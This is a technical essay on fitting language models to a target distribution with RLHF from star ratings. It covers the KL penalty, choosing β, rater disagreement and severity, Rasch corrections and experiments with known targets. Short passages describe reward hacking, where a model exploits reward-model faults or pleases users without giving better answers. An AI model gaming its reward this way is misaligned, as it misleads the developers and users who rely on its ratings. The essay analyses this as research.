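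A bounded rating also cannot remove an answer, because exp(r/β) is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents this as protection against collapse, because the best penalised model gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The protection is weak in practice. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, meat dishes kept a probability of only 0.0001.

Ratings also cannot create an answer that the reference model never gives, because if π_ref(y) is zero, multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a version of this for a method that trains toward a tilt of a frozen model. When the old and new behaviours do not overlap, the method can only reweight behaviours that the frozen model already has, so it cannot restore one that the model has lost.

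Language models give almost every string of text some probability, so exact zeros are uncommon, but a very small probability causes much the same problem. If a recipe has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, users will probably never see it and so can't rate it. The formula for the best model still gives that recipe a probability, because it assumes the rating is available.

The ratio of preferred to non-preferred probabilities can grow without limit, because an answer may be possible under one distribution and impossible under the other. Takahashi and colleagues describe a case in which density ratios against the reference model are bounded. If the target's answers make up at least a share α of what the reference model already produces, none of these ratios can exceed 1/α. The original recipe service meets this condition with α = 0.4, which matches its largest density ratio of 2.5. The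 condition sets only an upper bound, so an answer that is very rare under the target can still have a ratio close to zero, and a bounded rating may be unable to suppress it enough.

### Matching β to the ratings

Ratings with the right relative spacing are correct for only one value of β. Call that value β₀, and let λ be β₀ divided by the β that the developer actually uses. The best model is then

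π_β(y) ∝ p*(y)^λ × π_ref(y)^(1−λ),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Yang and colleagues derive this for distillation, with the teacher in place of p*. When λ is 1, the result is the target. When λ is between 0 and 1, training stops short, and when it is above 1, training overshoots.

For the recipe service, doubling β from 0.546 to 1.09 gives probabilities of about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, which are 0.070 nats from the target. Halving β gives the earlier model after round 2, which is 0.169 nats away. The model depends only on the ratio of the ratings to β, so a developer who halves both will get the same model as before. *D^2-OPD* (2026) notes the same dependence in distillation, where the distance from the teacher depends on both the scale of the log ratio and the coefficient.

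The average rating cannot be used to detect an overshoot, because it keeps rising as training passes the target. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *DreOPD*, which presents a distillation method for image generators, that the average reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards divided by β₀, and a variance cannot be negative. For the recipe service, the rate at the target is 0.28, so raising λ from 1 to 1.1 adds almost 0.03 to the average rating.

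Overshooting can be useful. Yang and colleagues gave one student several teachers, each specialised in a different domain. With λ above 1, the student outperformed every teacher on tests of mathematics and programming. The teachers were not ideal models, and going further in the direction they had improved produced more correct answers. Lin and colleagues report similar gains on most of their image measures. But if the developer wants the proportions in p*, going beyond them is an error.

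The developer needs outside information to choose β, because the ratings 1, 0.5 and 0 fit a family of targets, one for each value of β. A single known proportion can be enough. If the spacing of the ratings is right and the developer knows that half of all suggestions should be vegetable dishes, β has to be 0.546. For binary rewards, Dymetman similarly suggests choosing the desired share of approved answers and calculating β from it. If users now approve of half the answers and the developer wants them to approve of 90%, the odds of approval have to rise from 1 to 9, so β is 1/ln 9, or 0.455.

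One value of β also has to suit every prompt. Subtracting a prompt's average score is harmless, but Zhu and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores, which is a problem because it removes differences in spread between prompts. Suppose one prompt's images have scores from 0 to 1, and another's have the same pattern squeezed between 0.45 and 0.55. After both steps, the two sets of rewards are identical, so training changes the odds equally for both prompts. If the original scores had been correct log ratios, the second prompt would have needed much smaller changes. A developer might still divide by the standard deviation because it makes training more stable or because the spacing of the raw scores was meaningless.

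### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds, with each round's model as the reference for the next. If the ratings stay the same, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the model is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β),

which is what a single round with a penalty strength of β/k would have produced. Two rounds at 0.546 equal one at 0.273. The earlier run with β = 0.1 is the equivalent of about five and a half rounds. A developer could therefore choose a cautious β for each round and still end up with a very weak penalty overall. The same arithmetic lies behind the overshoot that Kim and colleagues found in REBEL.

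The ratings were right only for the first round. Once the model matches the target, every density ratio is 1 and every log ratio is 0, so all the answers to a prompt should get the same rating. Users who liked the vegetable dish before will presumably keep giving it five stars, and the next round will train the model to suggest it even more often.

Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of drift in image generators whose reference model is updated to follow the model being trained. If the reference model follows too closely, the drift can amplify reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the reward. Among other measures, they add a second penalty for departing from the original pretrained model.

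A second penalty can help, as a small extension of the derivation shows. Suppose that each round penalizes moving away from the previous round's model with strength β₁ and moving away from the original model with strength β₂. When the process settles, the new model equals the previous one, so the first penalty no longer pulls it in any direction. The first penalty therefore affects only how quickly the process settles, while the ratings and the second penalty determine the final model, which is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β₂). With β₂ = 0.546, the recipe service would settle at its target and stay there however many more rounds the developer ran.

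### Ratings that depend only on the target

*Beyond RLHF* starts from a different link between people's judgements and the target. It assumes that the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

p*(a)^γ / [p*(a)^γ + p*(b)^γ],

where γ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in target probability show up in the choices. With γ = 1, people prefer the vegetable dish to the meat dish in 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of comparisons. With γ = 0.5, they do so in 61%. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the hidden score of an answer is γ × ln p*(y), and the reference model does not appear in it.

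Such raters have an easier job because they only need to judge how typical an answer is of the ideal model. But their scores do not satisfy the log-ratio condition. If a developer uses them as the reward in ordinary RLHF, the best model is proportional to π_ref × p*^(γ/β). For the original recipe service with β equal to γ, the probabilities are 0.345, 0.310 and 0.345, so vegetables and meat are equally likely.

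The proposed correction adds an entropy bonus with weight γ. With no KL penalty, the best model is then p* itself, whichever model training starts from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recipe example needs ratings of 1, 0.44 and 0, with γ at 1.09. The same values work equally well for the second reference model, which had too many vegetable dishes, because the entropy bonus lowers the probability of any answer that becomes too common.

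Under this assumption, ordinary RLHF with a fixed β keeps the model tied to the reference model however much data the developer collects. If β shrinks as the data grow, the model collapses. In the paper's toy experiment on random distributions with ten prompts and ten possible answers, the error of RLHF levels off above zero even with the best β for each amount of data, while the error of the corrected method keeps falling. The paper also proves that the corrected method's expected KL divergence, with the target as the first argument, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is the target, that rewards are bounded and that the rated answers cover the target's answers well enough.

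On real text, a 6.9-billion-parameter model that summarises posts beat human-written summaries 84% of the time with the corrected method and 82% of the time with RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. The true target for summaries is unknown, so these win rates do not show which model was closer to it.

The central assumption also seems doubtful for answers of different lengths. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so a particular good paragraph may be billions of times less likely than a particular short reply. For the assumption to hold with γ near 1, raters would almost always have to choose the short reply. A smaller γ weakens this preference but does not remove it. A density ratio is less affected because the reference probability in its denominator also falls with length.

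Bounded scores cause another problem when entropy replaces the reference model. A twenty-token translation has roughly 10^94 possible outputs. Suppose 10^20 of them are acceptable and get a rating of 1, while the rest get 0. For the acceptable outputs to have even half of the total probability, exp(1/γ) would have to be 10^74, so γ would be about 0.006. A one-star difference on a five-star scale, which is a quarter of the range, would then multiply an output's odds by more than 10^18. A reference model avoids this because it already gives nonsense very little probability.

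The theorem covers only the objective without the KL penalty. In practice, *Beyond RLHF* adds the penalty back alongside the entropy bonus. The best model is then a blend of the target p* and the reference model π_ref, proportional to p*^(γ/(β+γ)) × π_ref^(β/(β+γ)).

### The assumptions in full

Maximising user ratings with a KL penalty leads to the target distribution under these assumptions:

1. All users have the same target in mind for a given prompt, and it is the one the developer wants.
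2. For each prompt, ratings rise in a straight line with the log of the density ratio. Ratings for quality or typicality meet this only if they happen to line up with what the reference model gives too rarely.
3. A step on the scale means the same change in the log density ratio for every prompt. The starting level may differ between prompts, but the spacing may not.
4. The penalty strength β matches that spacing, counting all rounds of training together if the reference model moves.
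5. The scale is wide enough to express the largest and smallest density ratios at that β, and the reference model gives every answer in the target often enough for users to see and rate it.
6. Different users would give the same answer the same rating, or the developer can correct for the differences, so that an answer does not gain or lose because of who happened to rate it.
7. Ratings keep their meaning while the model learns to maximise them. This fails if the model exploits a reward model's errors, or learns to please users without giving them better answers.

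## Theory: what happens when raters disagree or use the scale unevenly

Two of these assumptions are that all raters have the same target in mind and that they all use the scale in the same way. Either can fail while the other holds. One user may want mostly vegetable dishes and another mostly meat, while both use the stars in the same way. Or two users may want the same dinners, but one gives four stars where the other gives five. The developer sees scattered scores in both cases, but the remedies differ.

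### Averaging ratings from people with different targets

Suppose half of a recipe service's users want vegetable dishes (A) 90% of the time, fish (B) 9% and meat (C) 1%. The other half want meat 90% of the time, fish 9% and vegetable dishes 1%. The reference model suggests each kind a third of the time. Both groups are ideal raters, so each group's scores satisfy the log-ratio condition for its own target. With β = 0.222, the vegetable group rates A, B and C at 1, 0.49 and 0, and the meat group rates them at 0, 0.49 and 1.

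Write p_g for the target of group g and w_g for its share of the ratings. The average rating is then

Σ w_g × r_g(y) = β × Σ w_g × ln p_g(y) − β × ln π_ref(y) + a constant.

Putting this into the formula for the tilted distribution cancels the reference model and leaves

π(y) ∝ p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × …

This is the normalised geometric mean of the groups' targets, also called geometric or logarithmic pooling. A mixture would instead be their ordinary average, which is a very different distribution.

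| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable group's target | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Meat group's target | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Mixture of the targets | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
| Best model with averaged ratings | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |

The two groups agree only about fish, which both want 9% of the time. Training on their averaged ratings gives them fish 32% of the time. One group's high ratings for vegetables cancel the other's low ones, and the same happens with meat, so both foods average 0.5. Fish averages 0.49 because both groups give it a middling rating.

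Whether that is an error depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. According to an identity in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), when the model comes first, the weighted average of its divergences from several distributions equals its divergence from their geometric mean, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The geometric mean therefore has the lowest possible average divergence from the two targets, 1.27 nats, compared with 1.43 for the mixture. When the targets come first, the mixture is better, with an average of 0.58 nats compared with 0.73 for the geometric mean.

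The geometric mean protects people from answers they would almost never accept. If the vegetable group were vegetarians whose target gave meat one chance in a million, the pooled model would suggest meat only 0.5% of the time, even though half the users want it 90% of the time. A developer might welcome this veto for dangerous advice, but much less for dinner suggestions. A bounded scale weakens the veto, since nobody can score an answer below 0.

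### Why a wider range of scores gives more influence

Each group's exponent in the geometric mean is its share of the ratings, not of the users, so a group that rates twice as often counts twice as much. A group that uses a narrower range of scores counts for less. If the meat group never gives fewer than two stars or more than four, its ratings for A, B and C become 0.25, 0.49 and 0.75, with every gap half as large as before. The exponent on its target falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the other 0.25 goes to the reference model. The service now suggests vegetables 53% of the time, fish 29% and meat 17%, even though the two groups are the same size and rate equally often.

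Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, analyses a similar effect among agents that each train a model on their own preference data while observing one another's models. In one version, they all converge on the answer with the highest weighted sum of rewards, where an agent's weight is its influence in the network divided by its penalty strength. In one example, an agent with a quarter of the influence prefers its favourite answer by 6 points, while the other two agents, with three quarters of the influence between them, prefer a different answer by 1 point. The single agent's favourite wins because 0.25 × 6 is more than 0.75 × 1. When the same agents learn from comparisons against one another's current answers, that favourite loses, because a preference, however strong, can count for no more than a win probability of 1.

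A star scale also loosely limits how much influence one person can have. Someone who uses the whole scale, from one to five stars, has four times the influence of someone who only ever gives three or four. That seems right if the second person doesn't much care which answer they get. If they care a great deal and are just sparing with stars, it's a mistake, and the developer can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

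### Raters who want the same answers but score differently

Now suppose all users have the same target. Let q(y) be the rating that the log-ratio condition requires for answer y. A simple model of the score that user j gives is

score = a_j + b_j × q(y) + noise.

The offset a_j is higher for more lenient raters, and the slope b_j is larger for raters who spread their scores more widely.

If the kind of user who rates an answer doesn't depend on the answer, its average score is the average offset plus the average slope times q(y). The average offset is the same for every answer, so it has no effect, and halving the average slope has the same effect as doubling β. Severity alone therefore does no harm, even if some prompts attract more severe users than others.

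Lenient users become a problem when they supply a larger share of the ratings for some answers to a prompt than for others. If the vegetable dish merits 0.7 and the fish dish 0.6, but the people who rate the fish dish add 0.2 to every score, fish scores 0.8 and beats vegetables. With β = 0.1, training then divides the odds of vegetables over fish by 2.7 when it should have multiplied them by 2.7, so the odds are wrong by a factor of 7.4. A partial imbalance can also reverse the order. If lenient users supply 80% of the ratings for fish and 20% of those for vegetables, and everyone else scores accurately, fish averages 0.76 and vegetables 0.74.

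Differences in slope can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose an answer that deserves 0.9 is rated by users who halve every score's distance from the midpoint of 0.5, while an answer that deserves 0.8 is rated by users who score accurately. The better answer gets 0.7 and the worse one gets 0.8.

Average scores also depend on who chooses to rate. Suppose 100 people receive a casserole, of whom 5 love it (a score of 1) and 95 find it fine (0.6). Another 100 receive a curry, of whom 40 love it, 50 find it fine and 10 dislike it (0). If everybody rated, the curry would average 0.70 and the casserole 0.62. If only people who loved or disliked their dish rated it, the casserole would average 1.0 and the curry 0.8. Correcting for rater severity would not fix this, because the recorded scores are accurate and the error comes from the missing ones.

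Raters can differ greatly in severity even when they seem equally good. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. These two models correlated almost equally with the reference scores, at 0.50 and 0.53, because correlation ignores any constant that a rater adds or subtracts. On a separate set of English essays, the models differed far more than two trained people did, but correlation would miss severity in people for the same reason.

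### Noise, and what the ends of the scale do to it

A user may give the same answer four stars on Monday and three on Friday. If such errors average to zero for every answer, they don't change which model is best, because the penalised objective is linear in the ratings and so depends only on each answer's average rating.

The noise still increases the number of ratings needed. Suppose its standard deviation is one star, or 0.25. To measure the gap between answers that merit 0.7 and 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05, a developer needs about 50 ratings of each. If the standard deviation doubles, the developer needs about 200 of each. With fewer ratings, a weak penalty makes the problem worse, because training will favour answers that got lucky scores.

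Near the ends of the scale, errors don't average out, no matter how many ratings are collected. Suppose noise adds or subtracts 0.25 with equal chance. An answer that merits 0.5 gets 0.75 or 0.25, which average to 0.5. An answer that merits 0.95 would get 1.2 or 0.7, but users can't rate above 1, so its average is 0.85. An answer that merits 0.8 averages 0.775 for the same reason, so the gap between these two good answers shrinks by half, from 0.15 to 0.075.

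Clipping also penalises answers that divide opinion. Suppose two answers both merit 0.9, and users split evenly between scoring them too high and too low. If the scores for the first are off by 0.1, users give it 1 or 0.8, and its average is 0.9. If the scores for the second are off by 0.4, users would give it 1.3 or 0.5, but the scale stops at 1, so its average is 0.75. With β = 0.1, training makes the second answer about 4.5 times too rare relative to the first.

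### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest correction is to subtract each user's average score from that user's ratings, then divide by the standard deviation of those ratings. Without noise, this removes the offset and the slope exactly.

Standardising each user's ratings preserves only how good an answer was compared with the other answers that user rated. The method therefore assumes that everyone rated answers of similar average quality and spread. Suppose one user rates two good answers, which should score 0.8 and 0.9, and another rates two poor ones, which should score 0.2 and 0.3. After standardising, each user has one score of −1 and one of +1, so the answer that should score 0.3 ranks above the one that should score 0.8.

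Many users also rate too little for standardising to work. A user who has given only one rating, or five stars every time, has no spread to divide by. Someone who picks stars at random gets the same weight as a careful rater. If users have different targets, standardising also gives a person with mild preferences as much influence as one with strong preferences. In the example with the narrow-range meat group, it restores the even split between vegetables and meat, whether or not the group's narrow range reflected milder preferences.

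Anchoring avoids the assumption about equal quality by having every rater score some of the same answers, whose quality the developer already knows. Sunkavalli tried this on the twelve models, using 100 human-scored essays as anchors. Subtracting each model's average offset reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and adjusting the slope as well reduced it to 154. Most of the error therefore came from disagreement about particular essays. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them steadier but did not remove their bias.

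### Estimating severity with a Rasch model

Educational testing has long had the problem of strict and lenient examiners, and one of its standard tools is a family of models named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. These models estimate the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

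ln [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk.

Here θ_n is the quality of output n, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on criterion i, such as accuracy, and ρ_j is the severity of rater j. The threshold τ_jk is how reluctant that rater is to move from score k − 1 to score k, which lets the model describe a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. If two raters have the same thresholds but one's severity is 1 higher, the harsher rater's odds of giving the same answer four stars rather than three are 2.7 times lower.

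Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 people had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, and agreement between raters was poor to moderate. On raw averages, a model called T5 did best among the AI systems. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other sources, including the human writers. An unusually severe rater who also kept to the middle of the scale had given one of these models many of its scores. Some other systems had looked good because lenient people had rated them.

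That is a large change from correcting the ratings of 15 people, and some of it may not be real. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They had to fit the model separately for each source of summaries because they didn't have enough data to fit the sources jointly. A Rasch model has no natural zero, so comparing sources across these fits depends on their zeros being comparable.

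The model can distinguish a harsh rater from a bad answer only if different people score some of the same outputs, or if a chain of shared outputs connects them. Chatbot users mostly see only the answers to their own questions. If a user has rated just one answer and nobody else saw it, two stars could mean a poor answer or a harsh user, and no amount of such data will show which. A developer would have to show some answers to several users, or assume that similar answers are equally good.

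Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes Rasch models, in 18,000 simulated conditions based on AI benchmarks. The classical fitting methods could become infeasible on large datasets. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI systems to compare or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. The simulations had no raters, but a log with millions of users and a handful of ratings from each would presumably cause problems for the same methods.

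A single severity number may also be too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models that judged social media comments for hate speech. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did, but their severity varied with the survey item and with the group that a comment attacked. They applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, and were generally less ready to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. On five of the ten survey items, at least one threshold was out of order, so a higher response did not reliably mean more of the quality being rated. The thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no clear order. Yet the models agreed closely with one another on the violence item, so high agreement does not prove that a scale works.

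Sunkavalli found that language models compressed the scale on two of four English essay sets, scoring weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. There was no such compression on another set, and the pattern reversed on the last.

Even a perfect Rasch estimate would not be ready to use as a reward. The model measures quality in log-odds between neighbouring scores, and this scale may not be linear in the log density ratio. The model also assumes a single quality that all raters judge, so when people want different things, it can only treat their disagreement as noise or poor fit.

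### Separate models for groups

When users have different targets, a developer can train a model for each group. In the two-group example, every user would then get their group's target proportions, and the service's overall output would be the mixture, with fish at 9%. If the developer knows the groups in the training data but can't tell which group a user belongs to, the service can pick one of the two models at random for each request. The overall output is still the mixture, but users get the other group's dinners half the time.

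Splitting users into groups leaves less data for each group's model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) presents an algorithm that sorts users into clusters by which of several reward models best explains their choices. In the bound on its error, one term grows with the number of clusters, because each model is trained on data from fewer users, and another depends on how much users within a cluster differ.

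It is hard to group users correctly from their ratings. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) studied emotional support conversations in which people seeking help rated their supporters from one to five stars. They counted a user as part of the majority if more than 60% of that user's scores were four or five stars, which put 81.4% of conversations in the majority and 18.6% in the minority. This rule would also put a severe rater with ordinary tastes in the minority.

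Fu and colleagues' own figures suggest this happened a good deal. In the majority, emotional responses such as reassurance got high scores 94% of the time, against 91% for practical ones such as suggestions. In the minority, the figures were 44% and 33%. Measured in odds, emotional responses had almost the same advantage in both groups, a factor of about 1.5 in the majority and 1.6 in the minority. A Rasch model in which the two groups had the same tastes and differed only in severity would predict nearly the same pattern, including the wider percentage gap in the minority, which Fu and colleagues read as a difference in preferences.

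Fu and colleagues then trained two models to predict satisfaction, repeatedly assigning each user to the model that fitted their conversations better. In one version, the F1 score for detecting low ratings, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.29 to 0.80 in the minority but fell from 0.21 to 0.08 in the majority. The two models seem to have learned partly that one group gives low ratings and the other high ones. This helps predict ratings but is little help in deciding what a chatbot should say differently to each group.

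### Penalising disagreement

Another approach keeps a single model and avoids answers that divide people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, do this without any retraining. The model writes several candidate answers, and the method picks one by looking at the spread of its ratings as well as the average. The main formula replaces the average with

V = −(1/κ) × ln (average of e^(−κ × rating)),

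where a larger κ means more caution. Suppose everyone gives one answer 0.7, while half the users give another 1 and the other half give it 0.4. Both average 0.7. With κ = 5, the first keeps its value of 0.7 and the second drops to 0.53. A simpler variant subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Zou and colleagues derive it as a cautious estimate of an answer's true average, assuming that ratings are bounded and that the raters are independent draws from the same population.

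In the test with human raters, the best-performing variant considered only candidates whose V was close to the highest and picked the one with the least disagreement. Compared with picking the highest average, it raised the mean human score from 7.56 to 8.08 and cut the typical spread between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. The gains were largest on the prompts where people disagreed most. The higher mean is a little surprising, because no rule can beat picking the highest average if the averages are correct. The method must have gained by avoiding answers whose estimated averages were too high, which is useful even if disagreement itself doesn't matter.

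Developers usually don't have several ratings of the same answer. For these cases, Zou and colleagues reword the answer slightly and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of the change correlated with human disagreement at 0.65, or 0.41 after they controlled for the answer's length and average score. They present the method as a way to flag prompts where people are likely to disagree, not as a calibrated measure of how much they disagree.

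Penalising disagreement does not help recover a mixture of targets. In the two-group example, subtracting half the standard deviation from each average would leave fish at 0.49 and lower vegetables and meat to 0.25. A model trained on those scores with β = 0.222 would suggest fish 59% of the time, although nobody wants it more than 9% of the time. If some raters score more harshly than others, an answer can also look controversial when they all think equally well of it.

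### Should there be one pooled score?

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) make the best theoretical case for pooling. They suppose that users fall into types, each with its own rewards, and that a developer must serve them all with one model. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. A rule such as "choose the answer that the least satisfied type likes best" can therefore give different results for the same data, depending on which constants the developer picks. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, possibly plus a constant, avoids this. Equal weights for all users are the natural choice. They add that a single model may be preferable anyway where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

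The argument applies fairly well to star ratings, since a user's offset is also an arbitrary constant, but it doesn't cover the slope. Doubling one user's ratings changes that user's weight in the sum, which can change the result. Choice probabilities fix the unit in the Bradley–Terry model, but nothing similar fixes what one star means.

Ratings have an advantage over comparisons when raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, however many a developer collects. In their example, a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average reward. But direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a reward model, ranks medium summaries first because they narrowly win more comparisons.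 With anonymous ratings, the developer can compute the average reward, provided people use the scale in comparable ways.

Pooling ratings can hurt small groups the most. If the meat group made up a tenth of the users instead of half, a mixture would suggest meat 9.9% of the time. The best model under averaged ratings would suggest it 2.3% of the time, even if every user rated honestly and used the full scale.

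## Experiments in which the target is known

Developers can seldom write out their target distribution, but experimenters can choose one and check whether training brings a model closer to it. They have set the proportions of different outputs that a model should produce, distorted a score whose true value they knew, and simulated users with weaknesses they had specified.

### Rating toward fixed proportions

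Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *NANO*, wanted a model to write sentences about restaurants, with a quarter of the sentences about each of American, Japanese, Mexican and Vietnamese food. They used a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is small by current standards. The raters knew the target proportions. In each round, they saw up to 40 generated sentences and gave higher scores to the kinds that needed to occur more often and lower scores to the rest. Fan and colleagues then trained the model on the ratings collected so far and generated another batch. They stopped after at most seven rounds and fewer than 300 rated sentences.

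The raters used a scale from 1 to 5, on which 3 is neutral. Each token of a rated sentence adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes small, and the term has the weight

k = |rating − 3| / 2.

A 1 or a 5 therefore has full weight, a 2 or a 4 has half weight, and a 3 has no effect. For a rating above 3, the term is −k × ln p(token), so training makes the sentence's words more probable. For a rating below 3, training removes each token in the sentence from the model's predictions at that point, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and moves the model toward the result. Suppose the model predicts "sushi" with a probability of 0.6, "tacos" with 0.3 and "pho" with 0.1, and a rater gives a score below 3 to a sentence with "sushi" at that point. Training then moves the three probabilities toward 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Fan and colleagues report that the more obvious method,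 directly lowering the probability of the rejected words, tends to stop the model from writing fluent sentences.

A second network, the critic, learns from the same ratings and guides the writing. At each step, the system finishes the sentence several times and keeps only the next token from the version the critic scores highest. In a separate test, in which every sentence was supposed to be about politics, accuracy was 98% with the critic and 23% without it.

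| Cuisine | Target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 25% | 7.0% | 28.9% |
| Japanese | 25% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| Mexican | 25% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Vietnamese | 25% | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 0% | 86.8% | 16.4% |

The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between two sets of proportions, gives the share of sentences that would have to change category to match the target. It fell from 86.8 percentage points before training to 20.3 after. Most of the remaining distance came from sentences about none of the four cuisines. The percentages match whole-number counts out of 128 sentences (37, 22, 22 and 26 for the four cuisines), and with so few sentences the differences among the four could easily be chance.

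The method did better on short biographies, where the target was 40% artists, 40% scientists, 10% businesspeople and 10% athletes. The total variation distance from the target fell from 67.6 points to 7.1. An earlier method by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, which uses stated proportions instead of human ratings, had reached 28.3.

This is good evidence that a few hundred ratings can move a model toward a target distribution, but the ratings were unusual in that they depended on how often the model already wrote about each cuisine. A well-written, accurate sentence about sushi should get a 5 in the first round, when 2.3% of sentences are about Japanese food, but a 3 if that share reaches 25% and a 1 if it reaches 40%. The score measures the gap between the current frequency and the wanted one. Unlike a diner's satisfaction, it therefore shrinks to neutral as the model approaches the target,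 which leaves no signal for further training. The score also has the sign that the log-ratio condition requires.

Raters can do this only if they know the target and see many outputs together. Even a batch of 40 gives only a rough estimate, because a cuisine with a true share of 25% will often appear anywhere from five to fifteen times. The ratings also go out of date. Each round starts again from the original GPT-2 and uses all the ratings collected so far. A cuisine that was rare at first therefore keeps its early high scores after it has become common, and later low scores have to offset them.

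### Counting instead of rating

If the raters know the target and the current proportions, their job is mostly arithmetic, and a program can do it for them. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, a method from Meta, do this for language models. For each prompt the model writes 16 or 32 answers, a program sorts them into categories, and each answer gets a reward that depends on how common its category is. The simplest rule is

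reward = target share − current share.

Each measure of distance between distributions gives its own reward rule. Minimising KL divergence with the target first gives target share ÷ current share − 1, and with the model first it gives log(target share ÷ current share). The choice matters most for rare categories. Suppose a category should have a share of 25% and has 2.3%, as Japanese food did at the start. The simple difference, target share − current share, gives a reward of 0.23, and the two KL rules give 9.9 and 2.4. If the share falls to 0.1%, the difference rises only to 0.25, while the KL rewards rise to 249 and 5.5.

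Kulkarni and colleagues tested the rules on a four-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems in five natural languages and programming problems in five programming languages. They started from versions of the model that used all five languages about equally. Training that rewarded only correct answers shifted the model toward Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, Spanish on another and Python for programming. With an added reward for proportions, every run aimed at equal shares ended closer to them than the best run without that reward. A harder target gave three of the languages a third each and the other two no share. The simple difference missed this target by the most on all three sets of problems.

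The proportions improved, but the typical share of correct answers was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than after training on correctness alone, partly because the programming target moved the model away from the languages it was best at. In some runs, a wanted category also fell below 2% of answers. The method can't bring back a category that is missing from a batch, because the batch contains no answer of that kind to reward.

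*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses no rater. It fine-tunes a model to produce set proportions of, for example, men and women in an occupation, then measures the average gap from the target over 100 runs. Both methods require that a developer can name the categories and state the target proportions. Fan and colleagues had also tried ratings on a goal for which a developer could do neither.

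### Two people with different targets

Fan and colleagues asked two people to train separate copies of GPT-2 to complete three openings: "Surprisingly,", "The hotel is very awesome because" and "The restaurant is disgusting because". Unlike in the cuisine test, each person scored how well a completion fitted their own idea of surprising, awesome or disgusting, which is much closer to what an ordinary user does. Each person rated 64 sentences per opening, in four rounds of 16. Fan and colleagues then shuffled together 50 new sentences from each person's model and had both people rate all 100.

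| Opening | Rater | Original model | Model trained by annotator 1 | Model trained by annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly | Annotator 1 | 2.13 | 3.54 | 2.78 |
| | Annotator 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.86 |
| Hotel | Annotator 1 | 2.63 | 4.34 | 3.76 |
| | Annotator 2 | 2.69 | 4.54 | 4.92 |
| Restaurant | Annotator 1 | 3.69 | 4.76 | 4.60 |
| | Annotator 2 | 2.81 | 4.16 | 4.48 |

Each annotator gave a higher average score to the model trained on their own ratings, for all three openings. Annotator 1's preference on restaurants was not statistically significant (p = 0.112), and annotator 2's was borderline (p = 0.050). The difference in taste was clearest for hotels, where annotator 1's model tended to praise the rooms and annotator 2's the location.

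The improvement was much more personal in some cases than in others. Training on annotator 1's ratings raised annotator 2's average for hotels by 1.85 points, compared with 2.23 points from training on annotator 2's own ratings, so most of the gain came from something both people liked. For "Surprisingly", the corresponding gains were 0.04 and 0.86.

The table also shows why scores from different people are hard to compare. Annotator 2 scored all three hotel models higher than annotator 1 did, and all three restaurant models lower, so a single correction for severity would make either the hotel or the restaurant comparison worse. Annotator 1's hotel model got 4.54 from annotator 2 and 4.34 from annotator 1, but this does not show that it suited annotator 2 better than the person whose taste it had learned. Comparing scores from the same rater avoids the problem, and the claim of personalisation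 depends only on that comparison.

Two annotators are a very small sample, and a model that praised the location in all fifty sentences might have scored just as well with annotator 2.

### Coarse, noisy and skewed scores

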